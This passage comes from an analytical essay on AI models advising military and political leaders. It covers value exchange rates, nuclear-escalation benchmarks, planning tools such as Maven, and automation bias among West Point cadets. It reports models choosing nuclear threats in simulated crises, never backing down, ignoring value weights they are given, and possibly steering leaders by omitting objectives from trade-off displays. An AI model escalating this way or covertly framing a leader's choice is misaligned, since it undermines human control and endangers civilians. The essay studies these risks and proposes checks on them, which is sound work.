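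Changing the model matters far more. Chupilkin repeated one scenario, a war over spheres of influence, on four other models. The last two columns below show how many military deaths one point of domestic support offsets and how much of the variation in scores the seven features explain.

| Model | Average score | Domestic support | Military deaths | Deaths per point of support | Variation explained |
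|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.7 | +26.4 | −5.0 | 1,190 | 74% |
| GPT-4o | 2.1 | +1.0 | −0.9 | 270 | 6% |
| Claude Haiku 3.0 | 26.5 | +6.2 | −1.6 | 850 | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 39.1 | +18.7 | −16.7 | 250 | 37% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.6 | +13.5 | −5.6 | 540 | 39% |

Chupilkin calls the results "remarkably consistent" across models, and domestic support raises the score in all five. But the exchange rate varies almost fivefold, and a higher chance of victory lowered Claude Sonnet 3.5's score by 7.7 points. For GPT-4o, which nearly always answered close to zero, the seven features explain almost none of the variation in its scores. The models are also old, so the figures are weak evidence about the systems that militaries use today. The method is inexpensive enough to repeat on each new system.

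Exchange rates become unstable when an effect is close to zero, because calculating them means dividing by that effect. GPT-4o's estimate for civilian deaths is −0.4, with a margin of error that includes zero, so its exchange rate for a civilian life could be almost any number. *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (2026), a study in which models and people decided whether to give a task to a human worker, handles this problem by comparing the inverse of each exchange rate, which stays manageable. Three models chose accuracy over the worker's enjoyment every time the two conflicted, so their choices show only that their exchange rates are beyond the range tested.

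### Prices that change with the task

*Utility Engineering* (2025) measures how models value lives more directly, by fitting a utility to outcomes such as "N lives saved in a given country". For each kind of outcome it fits a logarithmic curve:

U(N) = a ln N + b

An exchange rate is the number of lives in one country that gives the same utility as a stated number in another. If a is 1 for both countries and their b values differ by 0.7, one life in the country with the higher b counts as much as about two in the other. In GPT-4o's exchange rates, a life in Pakistan counted for more than a life in China, which counted for more than a life in the United States.

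On this curve, saving 100 people instead of 10 adds as much utility as saving 1,000 instead of 100, so each further life counts for less, as in psychic numbing. If *a* differs between two countries, the exchange rate depends on how many lives are at stake, so a rate measured with dozens of lives may not apply to a war.

The weights a model gives to outcomes also vary with the task. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, asked five models to make the same kinds of choice while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all. The models' ranking of 50 outcomes stayed broadly the same, but the rates at which they traded one outcome for another shifted by a median factor of 2.47. Rewording the question or changing the amount of randomness in the answers made far less difference. In a related test with rankings of countries,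 the task affected the smallest model least and Claude Sonnet 4.6 most, so more capable models may not be more stable.

A shift of that size would be enough to change the recommendation in the strait. If an AI staff valued an ally at 40 deaths in one document and about 16 (2.47 times less) in another, the second value would fall below the flip point of 31. The convoys would rank first in one document and the blockade in the other. Trhlik and colleagues didn't test a military briefing, so a contractor who measures a model's values with bare questions shouldn't assume that those values will hold in a memo to the president.

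### Simulated crises

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test of escalation. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, half of them about escalation. Eight models answered every version of each scenario five times, with the options in random order, for a total of about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model could choose restraint, a conventional threat or attack, or a nuclear threat or attack. The share of nuclear choices ranged from 8 percent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, another Chinese model. For the models with the highest shares, most of these choices were threats rather than attacks.

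Some of the variation came from factors that a leader might want to affect the answer, and some came from factors that shouldn't affect it. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. That could reflect a sensible judgment about North Korea's position or a stereotype from the training data. Three models chose nuclear options more often when given sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and mentioned a nuclear strike as a possible response. Jensen and colleagues also cite an experiment in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

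All five runs gave the same answer on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. Even a model that gave one answer 85 percent of the time would give it five times in a row only 44 percent of the time, so this result is not close to guessing. Still, a leader who receives one run can't tell a near-certain recommendation from one that would change on the next attempt. If a model recommends a blockade in three runs out of five, telling the leader so is more honest than reporting only the blockade.

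Models can behave differently when they play a leader through a whole crisis. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against each other as leaders of opposing nuclear powers. None chose accommodation or withdrawal, even under acute pressure, though they sometimes reduced the violence. Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. Yet Gemini 3.1 Pro, from the same family as Gemini 3 Flash, chose no escalation in 58 percent of its answers in Jensen and colleagues' study. One explanation is that models put enormous weight on not backing down. Another is that a game against a rival invites competitive play in a way that a request for advice doesn't. A staff would need to test the model in the role it will have.

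### Stated weights, choices and instructions

Asking a model for its weights, though the easiest method, may not reveal the ones behind its decisions. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) distinguishes the principles in a model's answers to general questions from the pattern in its decisions on concrete cases. It predicts that the two will diverge because models learn from people, whose stated and actual preferences often differ.

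Preferences that researchers infer from a model's choices may not carry over to its other behavior. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) first had models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving people from terminal illness in different countries, and fitted a ranking for each model. It then made those outcomes depend on the model's success at a separate writing task. The paper reports a gap between the rankings and the models' behavior, although models should have worked harder for the outcomes they ranked higher if the fitted preferences were goals in the ordinary sense. A measured exchange rate therefore best predicts answers to the kind of question that produced it, so a planning system that writes orders or searches for targets needs its own test.

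Instructions clearly change models' choices. Trhlik and colleagues cite several studies in which telling a model to play a particular person reliably shifted its values. But a leader may not be able to set a weight precisely this way. In Ceyhan's system, the language model sometimes mistranslated what users wanted even when an ordinary program did the optimizing.

The staff can use a flip point to test a model in an afternoon. They give it the strait table, fix a point of escalation risk at 15 deaths, and value an ally at 10 deaths, then 20, 30, 40 and so on. A model that follows the instruction should recommend the blockade at 10, 20 and 30, and the convoys from 40 upward. If it recommends the convoys throughout, it isn't using the value it was given for an ally. Neither Chupilkin nor Jensen and colleagues ran such a test.

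It is safer to keep the weights out of the language model. The model can turn intelligence reports into estimates, and a short, printed formula can weigh them. But the estimates can still be biased. The convoys lose first place if their chance of escalation is 2.3 points higher, so a model slightly biased for or against them could change which option ranks first through that one estimate.

### What the planning tools show

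The US military already uses AI to prepare options, but the public knows much more about how fast these tools are than about the criteria they use.

Thunderforge is a planning project for the commands responsible for the Pacific and Europe. According to DefenseScoop (2025), it drafts plans, automatically wargames courses of action and compares their advantages, disadvantages and risks. In Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise*, an official at Indo-Pacific Command said the command would use the tool in its annual Pacific Sentry exercise. Scale AI develops Thunderforge and also employs several of the researchers behind the nuclear benchmark.

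In July 2026, the Army took an experimental planner called COA-GPT to a large exercise at Fort Irwin, California. Soldiers can direct it by drawing on a shared map, and it generates and compares options, according to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026). *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes a 2025 Air Force trial at Nellis Air Force Base in which an AI system had to build courses of action.

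Maven Smart System is the most widely used of these tools. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS that draws partly on unpublished documents from the contractor Palantir, estimates that the system has roughly 80,000 users. An officer can select a target that the software has detected, compare the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, and order the strike. Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched in June 2026, builds on Maven. Its software agents scan intelligence continuously and give commanders options "within seconds", according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*.

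In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, South Korean researchers Park, Shim and Kim (2026) propose a more complete system. It would automate the whole planning phase, from mission analysis to the choice of a plan.

| Tool | Status | What it shows the user, by public accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Thunderforge | In exercises | Several options, with the pros, cons and risks of each |
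| COA-GPT | Experimental | Several options and a comparison |
| Maven Smart System | In wide use | A ranking of weapons, with time to strike, distance and fuel |
| Agent Network | Launched June 2026 | Several options |
| South Korean design | Proposal | One selected plan |

Thunderforge's comparison sounds closest to a trade-off display, but a list of pros and cons doesn't show how much of one objective a plan gives up for another. Maven shows quantities suited to choosing an aircraft, but a political leader would need entirely different ones. None of these accounts mentions flip points or identifies who sets the weights. The Pentagon's announcement promises that Agent Network won't select or strike targets by itself and that commanders will make every decision, but it doesn't explain how the agents decide which options a commander sees. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US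 commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, reports continuing concerns about the power and governance of such agents.

### AI in the 2026 Iran war

According to CSIS, Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, or one every 86 seconds, although planners had presumably prepared many of the targets earlier. Within a week the total had passed 2,000. Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, called the campaign nearly double the scale of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003.

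Cooper also said that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot, and that AI could do in seconds work that had taken hours or days. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes his statement and adds that US combatant commands around the world have adopted such systems. CSIS notes that reporters have found the military used Anthropic's Claude through Maven during the war. AI also had defensive uses. The general in charge of Air Force special operations said one tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" (Seck, 2026, *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*).

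These accounts are about finding and striking targets. They don't describe an AI system that weighed the options Trump saw before the war, so they are evidence about speed and scale, and only indirectly about advice to presidents.

In the worst known error, a US strike on a school in Minab killed nearly 200 civilians. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, attributes the error to faulty historical data and a lack of human diligence, and says that AI tools were almost certainly involved in tracking, modeling or choosing the weapon for that target. If so, even a perfect display of the trade-offs would not have helped, because its figure for civilian deaths would have been wrong. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human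 approval may not ensure control when AI shortens the time to intervene.

### Deference at West Point

Approval means little if officers accept whatever the system recommends, a tendency psychologists call *automation bias*. The opposite error, *algorithm aversion*, can be just as deadly. In 1988, the combat system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down.

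*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested both errors on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Each cadet had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. An AI system or a human analyst then offered an identification, which was sometimes wrong, and the cadet could change their answer. The comparison group was 702 young people from nine countries, all with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

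In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time and the public 9.0 percent. In the rounds where the AI was wrong, the rates were about 8 and 18 percent after adjusting for differences such as age and sex. Cadets switched almost twice as often when the adviser had been extensively tested as when it was still in training, but this made little difference to how often the public switched.

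Kahn and colleagues think that military education and experience with AI may explain the difference. Skill could also explain some of it, since the cadets were right 77 percent of the time in the practice rounds and the public 52 percent, barely better than chance. The difference remained after a statistical adjustment for practice scores, but five rounds are a noisy measure of skill.

The results on aversion are harder to interpret. By the paper's count, both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds. But the 236 cadets had five easy rounds each, and four-ninths of those rounds included AI advice, which gives about 524 rounds. The analysis includes 516, so it seems to cover rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. If so, a cadet who was right and kept the same answer after the AI agreed would count as rejecting correct advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge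 that their measure can't separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own answer.

The cadets could check the advice by looking at the wings. Political leaders have a harder task because they can't observe the chance of escalation. They may therefore defer more than the cadets did, though presidents are also more used to rejecting advice.

### Deferring to the columns

A frontier display should make a president less likely to defer to the AI's choice between options such as the blockade and the convoys, because it shows them side by side. People in the robot experiment caught far more unsuitable recommendations when they saw alternatives. But the president may still defer, without noticing, to the system's choice of which columns to display.

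If an AI staff leaves allied support out of the strait table and keeps the other two weights in their original ratio, the blockade now ranks first, the air strikes second and the convoys third. The strikes with escorts drop off the frontier, as they did in the two-axis plot. The page still shows a frontier and accurate flip points, and it would probably feel more open than a bare recommendation of the blockade. Wood and colleagues warn that decision-support systems can undermine judgment through framing, and omitting a column is a strong form of framing.

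One remedy is to have leaders list their objectives before they see the page, so that the AI can't influence the list. An aide then compares the list with the page's columns. This takes two minutes. Researchers could test the remedy with the West Point method. They would give each officer an AI's single recommendation, a full frontier or a frontier with one column missing, have half of each group list their objectives first, and count how many officers notice the problem.

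### Reruns and second models

AI could make these methods practical in a crisis by speeding up the slow work of finding options and estimating their outcomes. According to CSIS, a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a 2003 cell of more than 2,000. If planning speeds up even a fraction as much, a president could have a trade-off frontier, its flip points and several sets of estimates within the hour. A quick second estimate would be especially valuable to a leader who hears from only one general.

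A single AI system may supply the options, the estimates and the picture presented to leaders. The same mistaken assumption about an enemy can then affect both which plans the system proposes and how safe they look. A human staff makes errors too, but its intelligence officer and its planner are different people who can contradict each other.

Averaging repeated runs of the model reduces only random error. Suppose its estimates of the convoys' escalation risk vary by about three points from run to run, and every run also shares a steady error of about three points. A single run is typically off by √(3² + 3²), or 4.2 points. Averaging 25 runs reduces the random part to 0.6 points, but the total error is still √(3² + 0.6²), or 3.1 points. An error of 2.3 points is enough to flip the recommendation, so 25 runs in close agreement could all be wrong.

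A second model helps if its errors differ from the first model's. In Jensen and colleagues' escalation scenarios, 27 of the 28 possible pairs of models gave significantly different patterns of answers, so a second model would often expose a disagreement worth discussing. But no pair differed significantly on whether a country should seek nuclear weapons. That agreement may reflect similar training as much as a sound answer, so a staff shouldn't count eight matching models as eight independent experts.

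Until recently, the Pentagon couldn't easily compare AI models on its classified networks. Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, said it had been "single-threaded on one vendor" there, meaning Anthropic. In 2026, after a dispute over limits on the use of Claude, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using it within six months, and Anthropic has challenged a related Pentagon designation in court. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to provide models on those networks. This makes comparisons possible, but it also means that the model inside a planning tool can change without any visible change to the tool. Because exchange rates differ so much between models, the staff should repeat the conjoint and flip-point tests whenever the model changes, and show political leaders any exchange rate that has changed.

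A second model, like a second team of analysts, needs different evidence from the first where possible. In Minab, a recent photograph or a call to someone who knew the town would have been a better check than running another system on the same faulty record.
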